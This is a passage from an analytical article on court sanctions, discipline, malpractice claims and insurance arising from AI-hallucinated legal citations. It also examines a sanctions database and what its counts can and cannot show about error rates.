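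Lack of time is unlikely to excuse a failure to check that a cited case exists. The law centre was an overstretched charity, and Forey described a very busy practice with no supervision. The court took some account of her circumstances when it decided against contempt. But it gave almost no weight to the argument that she may have lacked access to textbooks and subscription databases, because she could have searched the National Archives' free website. A US lawyer with an overnight deadline could point to the words "reasonable under the circumstances". That might excuse missing a nuance in a long opinion, but hardly a failure to look up whether the case exists, which takes seconds.

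Forey's lawyers argued that the law she stated was right even though her citations were wrong, and compared the citations to a tin with the wrong label but the right contents. Sharp thought this "entirely misses the point". The argument was also doubtful on the facts, because Forey had misstated the statute as well.

**Whether lack of intent is a defence depends on which power the court uses.** It can defeat a finding of contempt in England, and a finding of bad faith in the US if the lawyer did not consciously avoid the truth. It is no defence where the test is objective. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports that the Tenth Circuit sanctioned a lawyer over seven fabricated citations, although she said she had not meant to mislead anyone, because the appeal rule it applied does not require bad faith. Some lawyers therefore cite their lack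 of intent only to argue for a smaller penalty. In *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), a lawyer accepted that he deserved a sanction but asked the court to keep it to $1,000 because he had not meant to deceive and had corrected the error at once.

When Schwartz said in early 2023 that he hadn't known AI invents cases, the excuse was more plausible than it is now. Elrod wrote in February 2026 that if such ignorance had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so".

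### Litigants without lawyers

Most of these duties also bind people who represent themselves. The law journal article *Pro Se Litigants* (1993) explains that Rule 11 has expressly covered them since 1983, and New York's model rule applies to "every attorney or party". But self-represented litigants aren't subject to the rules of professional conduct and have no law licence to lose. A judge can also expect less of them, because what counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances.

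Some litigants do not know how to check a citation. In a tax case that Sharp describes, a woman relied on nine invented tribunal decisions, which she said had come from a friend in a solicitor's office. She asked the tribunal how it could be sure that the tax authority's own cases were genuine, and had not heard of the free websites where she could look up cases.

Courts are not always lenient about fabricated citations. Elrod cites a Mississippi case in which a self-represented plaintiff had to pay Amazon's costs of responding to his. In England, a High Court judge decided only "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly" against contempt proceedings over an invented Court of Appeal decision, because he doubted that anyone could prove the litigants knew it was fake. A Missouri court dismissed a litigant's appeal after he filed a brief with multiple fake citations, which may have been a heavier penalty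 than the $5,000 that Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm jointly had to pay.

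## What the record of sanctions shows

Most published counts of AI errors in court filings come from one database. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and research fellow at the business school HEC Paris, started it in April 2025 because he could find little data on whether hallucinations were a real problem for courts. By November 23, 2026, he had identified 2,334 cases, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

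The database is fairly good evidence of who gets caught and how judges respond, but much weaker evidence of how often lawyers file false citations, because it contains only errors that someone noticed and a court discussed.

### What counts as a case

Charlotin finds decisions for *AI Hallucination Cases* through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. He includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough. He also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved, which he describes as a judgment call. His rule leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, that a lawyer quietly withdrew, or that a judge saw but did not write about.

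Each of Charlotin's entries is one case, however many errors it involves. *Mata v. Avianca* is one entry, although Charlotin lists ten fabrications, a false quotation and seven misrepresentations for it. An entry may also involve no false citation, or no sanction. One of the earliest concerns a Brazilian lawyer fined for sending an electoral court a fable co-written with ChatGPT. For a 2023 case from Manchester, Charlotin notes that it is unclear whether the court made any formal decision.

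His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to search. On October 10, the US accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 entries. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) describes a separate British list, which reached 100 cases in the same month, including suspected ones. The US has far more lawyers and lawsuits, so the gap doesn't show that British lawyers are more careful.

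Charlotin's list can't be complete, even for the US, but it has many more entries than a keyword search finds. Garner, who writes a column on language for the *ABA Journal*, searched Westlaw for "artificial" near "hallucinate" and found 475 decisions by late July. The list had 1,240 US entries at about the same time.

Charlotin has also built citation-checking software based on the database, so he has some interest in the problem looking serious. But he told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered".

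### Growth, and a recent fall

The database grew quickly in its first 18 months. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, counted 116 cases on May 25, 2025. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) put the total at 719 in January 2026. By May 17, it was 1,455.

The table gives the US figures by year of decision. Most come from Langham's *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (2026), an article for the Maryland bar. The lawyer counts for 2023 and 2024 come from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, which analysed Charlotin's spreadsheet on October 12.

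| Year | All US entries | Self-represented litigants | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | not given | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | not given | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 308 | 208 |
| 2026, to July 27 | 668 | 405 | 256 |

By October 12, the number of lawyer entries for 2026 had risen to 361. A few of the other entries involve expert witnesses, and eight from 2025 and 2026 involve judges whose own decisions contained the errors.

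Self-represented litigants account for 59% of the database's US entries. They appear in only about 17% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, so they seem to get caught disproportionately often. But the database also covers state courts, which have many more self-represented litigants, so the federal figure may overstate the difference.

Recent counts are lower. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Part of this fall will probably disappear, because Charlotin finds some decisions late. Subtracting the 117 from the total of 2,334 leaves 2,217 decisions from before October, but the database had only 2,184 entries on October 10, so he must have added at least 33 older decisions in the next six weeks. The drop from the second quarter to the third was only 59. The fourth-quarter fall looks more like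 a real change. There have been about 2.2 decisions a day, compared with 4.8 in the second quarter, so late entries would have to more than double the count to close the gap.

### Which firms and which tools

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, an analysis for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, examines the lawyers in 114 US cases from Charlotin's database, covering June 2023 to October 2025. She read the court orders to find out who had filed what, then looked up the size of each firm, sometimes guessing that a lawyer worked alone because there was no website. Some cases involved more than one firm, so the total came to 129 firms.

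Half of these firms (50.4%) were solo practices, and another 39.5% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%. The rest were in areas such as bankruptcy and family law that don't divide neatly into two sides.

Most law firms are small, so small firms would make up most of almost any sample. To conclude that they are more careless, we would need to know their share of court filings, which Pfefferkorn doesn't give. Her explanation is still plausible. A lawyer working alone has no colleague to check a brief and often no expensive research database to check it with. A large firm may also be better at finding and correcting an error before a judge writes about it, which would keep the firm out of the database of cases even if its first drafts were no better.

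The figures on tools have a similar problem. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's cases named a tool, and 18 of those named ChatGPT. A year later, Vaquill found that 117 of the 587 US lawyer entries named a tool. About 57 named ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 Claude, and roughly 30 to 40 a product sold to lawyers.

ChatGPT's lead may only reflect how many lawyers use it. In the Texas survey, about twice as many attorneys used ChatGPT as used Westlaw or CoCounsel. In Vaquill's count, the ratio of ChatGPT to legal products is between 1.4 and 1.9 to one. The comparison is rough, since Vaquill's group includes more products and lawyers may prefer to blame a respectable one. But it doesn't suggest that ChatGPT users are caught disproportionately often, or that using a legal product makes a lawyer less likely to be caught.

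### A firm with a policy: *Johnson v. Dunn*

Butler Snow, a large law firm, was defending the former head of Alabama's prison system against a lawsuit by a prisoner. In May 2025 it filed two routine motions with five false citations between them. One of the motions was only about when the defence could question the prisoner under oath, since both sides already agreed that it could. One citation gave the Westlaw number of a maritime injury case.

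The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025) describes how unchecked citations from ChatGPT ended up in court motions. A junior colleague drafted the motions and sent them to Matthew Reeves, a partner. Reeves asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added them without looking them up. The colleague checked the additions for grammar and typing errors, then filed the motions. He told the court that he did not usually check citations his supervisors had added. Firms normally have senior lawyers check junior lawyers' work, but that doesn't catch mistakes the senior lawyer adds during the review.

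Judge Manasco removed three lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. The judge also required them to send the order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. Having to send out the order is probably worse than a fine for a lawyer with a busy practice.

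Manasco did not sanction the firm itself, finding that Butler Snow had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct". The firm had restricted the use of AI, and Reeves admitted he knew about the policy and had not followed it. The policy didn't stop the false citations, but it seems to have helped protect the firm from a sanction.

### The largest penalty: *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*

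The largest US penalty involving lawyers in the database came from a family dispute over an Oregon winery. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* divides the $110,204.38 total into a $15,500 fine and $94,704.38 of the defendants' legal fees. The briefs cited 15 non-existent cases and contained invented quotations.

The lawyers made matters worse by trying to cover up the fake cases. They deleted the cases but left in the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported, and the court refused to accept this as a correction. The defendants also suspected that the client, Couvrette, had used AI to draft the briefs herself. ABA Journal reports that her lawyers offered no evidence to the contrary, and that the judge wrote that the silence "speaks volumes". This may help explain why he permanently dismissed her claims, a decision she planned to appeal.

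The court called both the conduct and the remedies extreme, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), a Washington State Bar Association article. The case therefore shows how far a judge may go, but a lawyer who files one false citation and admits it at once can expect much milder treatment.

### Both sides at fault: *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*

Opponents are often the first to notice a false citation, as in *Mata* and *Johnson*. This safeguard is weaker if the opponent's lawyers don't check citations either. In a Mississippi dispute over a lawyer's unpaid fees, both sides cited non-existent cases, in three filings altogether. FindLaw reports that all four lawyers had signed filings, including the local lawyers working with colleagues from out of state.

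In June 2026 Judge Aycock removed all four lawyers from a case in which both sides had misused AI, fined them a total of $8,000 and barred two of them from practising in her district for two years, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026). She called it "an unusual scenario", according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*. Both clients had to find new lawyers but, unlike Couvrette, they kept their case.

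### A specialist product: *United States v. Farris*

In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, which also fined the two lawyers in *Whiting*, found errors in a brief written with Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel. LLRX's *Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the lawyer apparently used it after August 2025, so the tool was newer than the one in the Stanford-led test. According to Vaquill, the court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

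*Farris* shows that a lawyer can get into trouble even with a specialist product, but one case can't show how often this happens. Court orders also rarely include the prompts or the raw output, so it can be hard to tell which errors came from the software. In *Fletcher*, the court never established which of the lawyer's sources had produced the false quotations.

### What lawyers usually pay

Charlotin's database records no payment for most of the lawyers in it. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 US lawyer entries, or 27%. The median amount was $3,000, and 69 were $5,000 or more. These amounts include both fines and payments of the opponent's legal fees, which can be much larger. They exclude non-monetary penalties such as those in *Johnson v. Dunn*, which may harm a lawyer more than either.

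Langham describes "an ongoing crackdown", but her figures don't clearly support this. Courts imposed a monetary sanction in 97 of the 524 US cases from 2025 (19%), and in 58 of the 668 from 2026 up to late July (9%). The share that led to a disciplinary referral fell from 11% to 3%. The 2026 figures will probably rise, because courts can take months to decide on a penalty; in *Couvrette*, the second order came more than three months after the first. Judges may also be writing about smaller errors than before. Either way, the total number of sanctions has grown mainly because there are more cases, and there is no sign yet that the average case leads to a harsher penalty.

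### Why the count is not an error rate

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to lawyers, compares 955 US entries with about 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, a ratio of one in roughly 41,000. The ratio shows that very few lawsuits lead to a decision about AI errors, but it doesn't measure the risk of filing an unchecked brief, because many of the 40 million cases involved no AI and some had no legal argument in which to put a false citation. The 955 also includes only errors that were caught.

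The number of recorded cases depends on four things:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with a false authority × share of those detected × share of those that a court discusses and Charlotin finds

Estimating the risk requires the second term, but the database gives only the product of all four. It provides no way to tell what share of bad filings courts discussed. If they discussed one in two, the 587 lawyer entries would represent about 1,200 bad filings. If they discussed one in 100, the entries would represent about 59,000.

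Researchers can avoid the problem by checking filings directly, whether or not anyone complained about them. Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park did this with millions of filings from 2015 to 2025. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), they found no spike in invalid citations, and about 6% were defective every year, including the years before lawyers had language models.

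This is the best evidence so far against the idea that AI has flooded the courts with bad citations, but it doesn't show that AI has done no harm. In Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's test, GPT-5.1 got 6.57% of its citations wrong. If lawyers were already getting 6% wrong, replacing their citations with the model's would hardly change the total number of errors. But more of those errors would be cases that don't exist, rather than slips like a mistyped volume number, which usually still let a reader find the right case. Sobel and his colleagues acknowledge that it is very difficult to distinguish hallucinations from human error on this scale.

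The 6% also casts doubt on whether AI caused every error in the database. The tool is listed as "implied" for 321 of the 587 lawyer entries, so some of those errors may have been human. A completely invented case almost certainly came from AI, since Liu and colleagues describe such citations as exceedingly rare before it. A garbled quotation or a wrong page number could have come from AI or a person. Sobel and his colleagues argue that courts should treat an error the same way whatever its source.

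### More use, more detection or more carelessness

US entries rose about fourteenfold, from 37 in 2024 to 524 in 2025. More use of AI can't easily explain all of that increase, because the share of federal complaints with AI-written text only tripled over the same period in Shah and Levy's sample. If complaints are a reasonable guide to other filings, other causes would have to account for the remaining factor of nearly five.

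Better detection probably explains a good part of the rest. By 2025, opponents and judges knew what to look for. Charlotin also began collecting cases that April, so he had to look back for the 2024 decisions. Detection still takes time that courts don't always have. A federal judge in Texas who sanctioned a lawyer for a brief that cited only one real case complained of "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations", Bloomberg Law reported in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

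Lawyers may also have become more careless as they got used to the tools, but no source measures this directly. Garner points out that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check their citations and that firms have little reason to publicise a change in their habits.

Greater use of AI could explain most of the increase in 2026. At the pace of its first seven months, the year would have about 1,170 US entries, 2.2 times as many as 2025. The share of complaints containing AI text in early 2026 was 1.7 times the 2025 share.

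The fall since then needs a different explanation, because use seems to have kept growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools, which fits the evidence that some newer models rarely invent authorities. But judges may also have stopped writing about a problem that no longer surprises them, and the errors may have become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. If these have replaced invented cases, the count could fall while the number of misleading briefs stayed the same.

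### Whether sanctions deter

Several judges have concluded that small penalties don't work. Manasco wrote in *Johnson v. Dunn* that reprimands and modest fines had already proved to be "insufficient deterrents". Liu and colleagues note that the number of filings with fabricated citations kept growing despite predictions that sanctions would discourage them. Willison had hoped that the publicity around *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, but by May 2025 he could see that it had not.

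Sanctions clearly didn't deter everyone. But a rising count of errors doesn't show that they failed, because nobody knows how many errors there would have been without them. If AI use tripled and sanctions prevented half of the resulting errors, the number of errors would still rise by 50%. Better models would also reduce errors, so the recent fall doesn't show that sanctions worked.

Self-represented litigants are a rough comparison group for lawyers because they use the same technology, but have no licence to lose and often face lighter penalties. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York's state judges were not imposing big fines on them. Lawyers' share of the cases has barely changed, at 40% of US entries in 2025, 38% in the first seven months of 2026, and about 42% of those added between late July and October 12. That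 share should be shrinking if the threat of sanctions were making lawyers much more careful.

This is some evidence against a large deterrent effect, though not strong. Lawyers' use of AI may have grown faster than that of self-represented litigants, which would hide any improvement in how carefully lawyers check its output. Judges may also now be examining lawyers' briefs more closely.

The usual fine may also be too small to deter lawyers from filing unchecked work. Suppose that checking 30 citations takes two and a half hours and that the lawyer values an hour at $300. Skipping the check saves $750. On money alone, a $3,000 fine outweighs that saving only if the chance of having to pay it is above 25%. For a $110,000 penalty, a chance of 0.7% would be enough. Manasco's stated aim was to make the misuse of AI "unprofitable", and on this arithmetic a typical fine does so only if courts catch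 a large share of bad briefs. Public embarrassment, lost clients and removal from a case make the consequences considerably worse, which is why she relied on them.

But few lawyers make this calculation. Many of those who were caught seem to have believed that their citations were real, and a penalty can't deter someone who doesn't think they are taking a risk; it can only make the risk better known. Repeat offenders would be more informative, and Pfefferkorn found five lawyers involved in more than one case. However, one of them appeared in four cases within 30 days, so some of those filings may predate the first order. A proper test would take random samples of briefs from courts with heavy and light penalties, check every citation, and compare how the error rates changed after a well-publicised sanction.

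## Discipline, malpractice claims and insurance

A judge can fine a lawyer for a false citation, but in the US a lawyer normally loses their licence through a separate disciplinary process, and a client who wants compensation usually has to sue. The disciplinary process and the client's lawsuit can each follow a court sanction or begin without one.

### How a bar complaint proceeds

In Ohio, the state's disciplinary counsel or a bar association committee first investigates. If it files a complaint, the case goes to the Ohio Board of Professional Conduct, whose 28 members act as a tribunal and recommend a penalty, from a public reprimand to permanent disbarment. The Ohio Supreme Court makes the final decision. If either side objects to the recommendation, the court first hears oral argument, according to Court News Ohio's *Board of Professional Conduct Files Disciplinary Case Reports and Recommendations*.

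The bill for disciplinary proceedings is often the smallest part of the cost to the lawyer. In *Disciplinary Counsel v. Richard Steven Skelton* (2026), a case unrelated to AI, the Supreme Court of Ohio ordered a lawyer to pay $929.22 and suspended him for a year, six months of which he could avoid by committing no further misconduct. For the other six months, he could not appear in court, give legal advice or prepare legal documents. A lawyer who normally earns $15,000 a month would lose $90,000 over six months, and some clients would not come back.

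A disciplinary investigation may begin with a judge's referral. A Florida appeals court referred a lawyer to the state bar after finding at least 46 hallucinations in his filings, Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports. But a referral only asks the authorities to investigate, and some judges decide against one. In *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect*, a New York trial court found troubling ethical lapses but concluded they did not warrant a disciplinary investigation, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*.

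### The Ohio suspension

On November 24, 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four non-existent cases. The complaint against her covered five client matters, and the AI citations that led the headlines came from only one of them.

Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Wilson was representing a security company in a lawsuit against the city of Cleveland when the city told the federal court that four of the cases in her brief did not exist. The court ordered her to produce them or explain why she couldn't. She filed 1,395 pages of case law that included none of the four. At a hearing she offered three different cases, and did not admit using AI until the judge asked. The court fined her $7,500 in October 2025. She agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by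 her disciplinary hearing the following March.

The other matters involved neglected clients, incompetent work and false statements to courts. The most expensive was a roofing contract dispute that reached court in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. The clients later won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against Wilson. The fine for the AI brief is about 1% of the more than $647,000 she owes.

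Payne (2026), in *The Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends a lawyer for citing fake cases*, quotes the court's list of aggravating factors, which includes a pattern of misconduct and harm to vulnerable victims. One bad brief for a security company could hardly have established either factor. The suspension therefore suggests that citing invented cases strengthens the complaint against a lawyer already accused of other misconduct, particularly one who tries to hide the citations. It is poor evidence that a lawyer would lose their licence for citing four invented cases and promptly admitting it.

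The court also faulted Wilson over seven real cases that either lacked the quotations she attributed to them or did not support her argument, which stood out to John Ferrell, who chairs the Ohio State Bar Association's grievance committee. So a lawyer who checks only that each case exists can still face discipline.

### A struck brief and a failed clause

A client who sues a lawyer for malpractice generally has to prove that the lawyer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them a loss. Washington's standard jury instruction, quoted in Washington State Bar News' *Fessing Up* (2025), holds the lawyer to the skill, care, diligence and knowledge of a reasonable lawyer. The test is the same whether or not the lawyer used AI.

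Suppose a state sells a homeowner's house for unpaid tax after its warning letter comes back unclaimed. Her lawyer challenges the sale in a brief that cites six invented cases, the judge strikes the brief, and the state wins. If she sues the lawyer for malpractice, he plainly owed her a duty, and a quick database search will prove the breach by showing that the cases don't exist. Causation is harder, because she has to show that she would probably have won with a sound brief. The malpractice court in effect has to decide the tax dispute, as a "case within a case".

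This homeowner has a good chance of winning a malpractice claim, since a competent lawyer would have cited *Jones v. Flowers*. But if the state had also posted a notice on her door, she might have lost the house anyway, in which case the invented cases would not have caused the loss. Suppose the house was worth $200,000 and a sound brief would have had a 40% chance of winning. Under the usual US rule, she recovers nothing for the house because she would probably have lost, whereas a 60% chance would entitle her to the full value. English courts can instead award damages for the lost chance, so a 40% chance of keeping a £200,000 house would be worth about £80,000.

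Causation looks easier to prove when the sanction itself ends the case. The New York State Bar Association's article describes a court that struck a lawyer's filings and entered a default judgment against the client. The client would still normally have to show that its defence could have succeeded.

The lawyer may also blame the client. According to Jezebel's *You Might Want to Check That Your Lawyer Isn’t Submitting AI Slop*, the opponents in *Couvrette*, the Oregon winery case, suspected the client of drafting the briefs. One reason was that the briefs cited irrelevant free-speech cases, and she was pursuing a free-speech claim in another lawsuit. If she did draft them, a malpractice court might reduce her damages, although her lawyers still had a duty to check what they signed.

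A badly drafted contract raises different problems of proof. Suppose that in 2026 a manufacturer agrees to supply a customer for ten years at $2 million a year, with the price rising in line with inflation. The manufacturer's lawyer has an AI model draft the contract. Its price clause allows an increase only if both sides agree in writing, and the lawyer misses the difference. The customer agrees to small increases until 2031, when costs jump and it refuses another. If the inflation-linked price would have been $300,000 a year higher, the manufacturer loses $1.5 million over the remaining five years.

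Causation is easier to prove here than in the homeowner's case if emails from 2026 show that both companies had accepted the inflation term. If they had not, the manufacturer must show that the customer would have accepted it. The filing deadline may be a bigger obstacle. New York allows three years for a malpractice claim, normally counted from the mistake rather than its discovery, so the deadline could pass before the manufacturer knew anything was wrong.

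This mistake would not appear in a database of sanctions, because the lawyer filed nothing in court. If the manufacturer sued, its complaint might describe a badly drafted clause without mentioning AI, since the manufacturer may not know how the lawyer wrote it. The firm could also settle privately before anyone sued.

### How many clients have sued

Few lawsuits by clients over AI errors are public. One malpractice suit involves AI errors, but the client made them. Reaves, a Memphis law firm, sued its former lawyers at Baker Donelson after an employment case ended in a judgment of more than $3.6 million against Reaves. Bloomberg Law's *Memphis Law Firm Sanctioned Over Repeated Misuse of GenAI Tools* (2026) reports that Reaves's filings in the malpractice suit contained AI errors and that Reaves has to pay Baker Donelson for them.

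The insurance broker EPIC surveyed 13 malpractice insurers in 2026, and seven said they had seen more AI-related claims over the past year. In earlier surveys, insurers had worried about AI but had not seen claims (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*).

The published results don't include the number of claims or a definition of "AI-related", so for some insurers the increase could be from none to one. EPIC also has an interest in the risk because it arranges insurance for law firms. The 13 insurers together cover more than 80% of the 200 largest US firms, so the results mainly reflect large firms, while the lawyers sanctioned over AI errors mostly work at small ones.

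The insurers surveyed reported 15 malpractice claims of $100 million or more. Most came from business deals, and only one appears to have involved litigation (Sullivan, 2026, *More claims, bigger losses, new tech risks*). None of the published figures links these claims to AI, but they suggest that an AI error could cost the most in business deals, where a bad clause in a large contract can cost far more than the heaviest sanction for a false citation.

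### What insurance pays for

Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, explains that professional liability insurance, also called malpractice or errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, covers claims that a lawyer's mistake caused someone a financial loss. It would normally pay to defend and settle claims like the homeowner's and the manufacturer's, up to the policy's limit.

Lawyers usually have to pay fines themselves, because insurance policies commonly exclude fines and sanctions from the damages they cover. An order to pay the opponent's fees may fall under the same exclusion. Some policies pay part of the cost of defending a disciplinary complaint.

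Most US states don't require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance. A client who wins against an uninsured lawyer has to collect from the lawyer personally, which may be impossible. Wilson, for example, had made no payments toward her judgments and penalties.

The vast majority of law firms' insurance policies do not expressly exclude AI, according to IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*. Underwriters, who decide what an insurer will cover, have indicated that they will pay AI-related claims if the firm used AI appropriately. That condition may limit coverage, since clients mostly sue when a lawyer did something inappropriate. Much of the coverage depends on the policy's exact wording, an insurance lawyer told the ABA Journal.

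Even if a policy has no AI exclusion, an insurer might argue that a lawyer who passed on AI output unread never provided the "professional service" that the policy covers. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) warns policyholders about this argument. It seems weak for a court brief, because filing one for a client is an ordinary legal service, and firms buy malpractice insurance to cover careless work of this kind. An insurer would have a better argument if the lawyer had lied to the court, because policies commonly exclude dishonest acts. Covering up a false citation can therefore put the lawyer's insurance at risk as well as increase the sanction.

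AIG, W.R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators to approve explicit AI exclusions, according to a Financial Times report cited by the law firm Buchalter (2026). The exclusions apply to many kinds of business, but Insurance Insider US reported that law firms could be among the first to face them on professional liability policies. A month before that report, a lawyer at Sullivan & Cromwell had submitted a filing with more than 40 AI errors. A broadly worded exclusion could apply to much more than chatbots. *The Legal Intelligencer* gives the example of a crucial typo in a reply suggested by an email program.

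Lawyers' policies normally cover claims made during the policy year, even if the mistake happened earlier. If a client made a claim in 2031 over a contract that a law firm had drafted with AI in 2026, the firm's 2031 policy would have to cover it. If the insurer had added an AI exclusion in 2030, the firm could lose its cover for work it had done four years before the exclusion.

Snape reports that the insurance market for law firms is fairly stable for now because plenty of insurers want their business. Many insurers already ask firms extra questions about AI, even if the standard application form doesn't mention it. They want evidence that the firm understands the risks and is managing them. If a firm tells its insurer that it checks all AI output but doesn't, the insurer may contest a claim. English solicitors' firms have more protection because they must carry insurance that meets their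 regulator's minimum terms, which limit what an insurer can exclude.

### When the software was wrong

A firm that has to compensate a client may want to recover the money from the software company. This is usually difficult because software contracts commonly disclaim any promise that the output is accurate and cap the seller's liability, often at about a year's fees. If the manufacturer's law firm paid $50,000 a year for its AI tool, a cap at that level would leave the firm and its insurer with $1.45 million of the $1.5 million loss. A large firm may be able to negotiate a higher cap.

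A vendor can also reply that checking was the lawyer's job. The general counsel of LexisNexis wrote in Fortune (2026) that a lawyer who submits a hallucinated citation fails both the client and the court.

In August 2026, lawyers defending the insurer State Farm admitted that AI had generated fake cases in their filings (LAist, *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*, 2026). According to Brinsa's blog post *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, the lawyer who used the tool said she had believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself. She was wrong on both points. The firm might have a claim against the vendor, despite a general disclaimer, if the vendor had promised those features, but it would probably bear the loss if she had merely assumed them.

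### Whether avoiding AI could be negligent

Clients may one day sue lawyers for not using AI. Williams reports that in 2024 a New York State Bar Association task force raised the possibility of a duty to use it. Under the official comment on New York's competence rule, lawyers should also keep up with the benefits of technology as well as its risks.

Current law offers little support for a duty to use AI. A task force's suggestion does not bind a court, and a lawyer who knows a tool's benefits can still reasonably decide not to use it. Ordinary negligence law offers a better argument, because the standard of a reasonable lawyer can change as technology improves. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few other owners had fitted radios, but the court held that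 a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

Such a claim would be most plausible for a task like contract review. Suppose a lawyer reads 200 contracts by hand and misses the one with a clause that blocks a sale. If the version of an AI tool from that time were still available, the client could run the contracts through it to show that it would have found the clause. But the client would have to prove that a reasonable lawyer would have used the tool. The lawyer could reply that AI products miss clauses too, as they did in Vals AI's 2025 test. Newer tools may do better, but the client would need evidence of how often they miss clauses, and little such evidence exists for most legal tasks.

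## How sanctions shape the demand for evaluation

Sanctions might help produce the missing evidence on how often AI tools fail. In theory, fines and lost clients make errors more expensive, so courts and bar associations tell lawyers to learn their tools' limits. Lawyers would then ask vendors for error rates, and vendors and researchers would run tests to supply them. Some of this has happened, but few lawyers seem to ask for error rates, and much of the testing would probably have happened anyway.

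### Whether sanctions led to testing

Sanctions have influenced professional guidance on AI. The New York State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Access to Justice in 2025* (2026) includes testimony from Ronald Hedges, a retired judge, who cites *Mata v. Avianca* as a reason to worry about using AI for legal research. Snape reports that Rhode Island's Supreme Court issued guidance in June 2026 requiring lawyers to verify AI-generated citations before filing.

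Research has also influenced the rules. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, reproduced in Browning and Brescia's *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*, cites the Stanford-led test of legal research tools.

Some tests came directly from court cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson based their drafting prompts on filings that had contained false citations. Alexander's essay on CoCoBench, Thomson Reuters' internal benchmark, opens with a lawyer who files a citation that doesn't exist. The essay gives no error rates.

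Other tests were created for different reasons. The Stanford-led researchers were checking vendors' advertising claims. Harvey trains its own model on tasks like those in its benchmark, so it would have had a reason to build those tasks even if no court had fined a lawyer. Sanctions have probably done more to shift testing towards citations than to increase the total amount of testing.

### What buyers and insurers ask for

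A lawyer has to check every citation in a filing, however accurate the AI tool is. Learning that the tool's error rate is 1% instead of 5% might help her choose a tool or plan her time, but it doesn't change what she must do before she signs. Sanctions may therefore create more demand for software that checks citations than for measurements of the tools that write them.

Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work*, a guide for law firms, recommends independent benchmarks. But its suggested questions for vendors cover where they store data, who owns it, and which legal content and experts inform the product, not how often the tool gets a particular task wrong. A vendor wrote the list, so it is weak evidence of what firms ask.

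The guide also gives buyers a reason to read the benchmarks themselves. It says that CoCounsel beat lawyers by more than ten points on each of four tasks in Vals AI's February 2025 test. That can't be right for two of the tasks, because the best product from any company led the lawyers by only four points on extraction and tied with them on chronologies. The guide's writer may have meant CoCounsel's average lead over the four tasks, which was nearly 12 points.

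Insurers mostly ask about procedures. A law firm owner told the Law Gazette, which covers English solicitors, that this year's insurance renewal form included questions about AI policies, risk plans and how staff used AI. Gallagher, an insurance broker, reports that US insurers are beginning to ask similar questions. It advises firms to have an AI policy that lists approved tools and requires a person to verify all AI-generated work before it goes out.

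These questions make sense for an insurer that lacks better data. Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* points out that claims can arrive long after the mistake. By the time an insurer had enough claims to compare AI tools, lawyers might no longer be using them.

### What New York's courts and bar ask for

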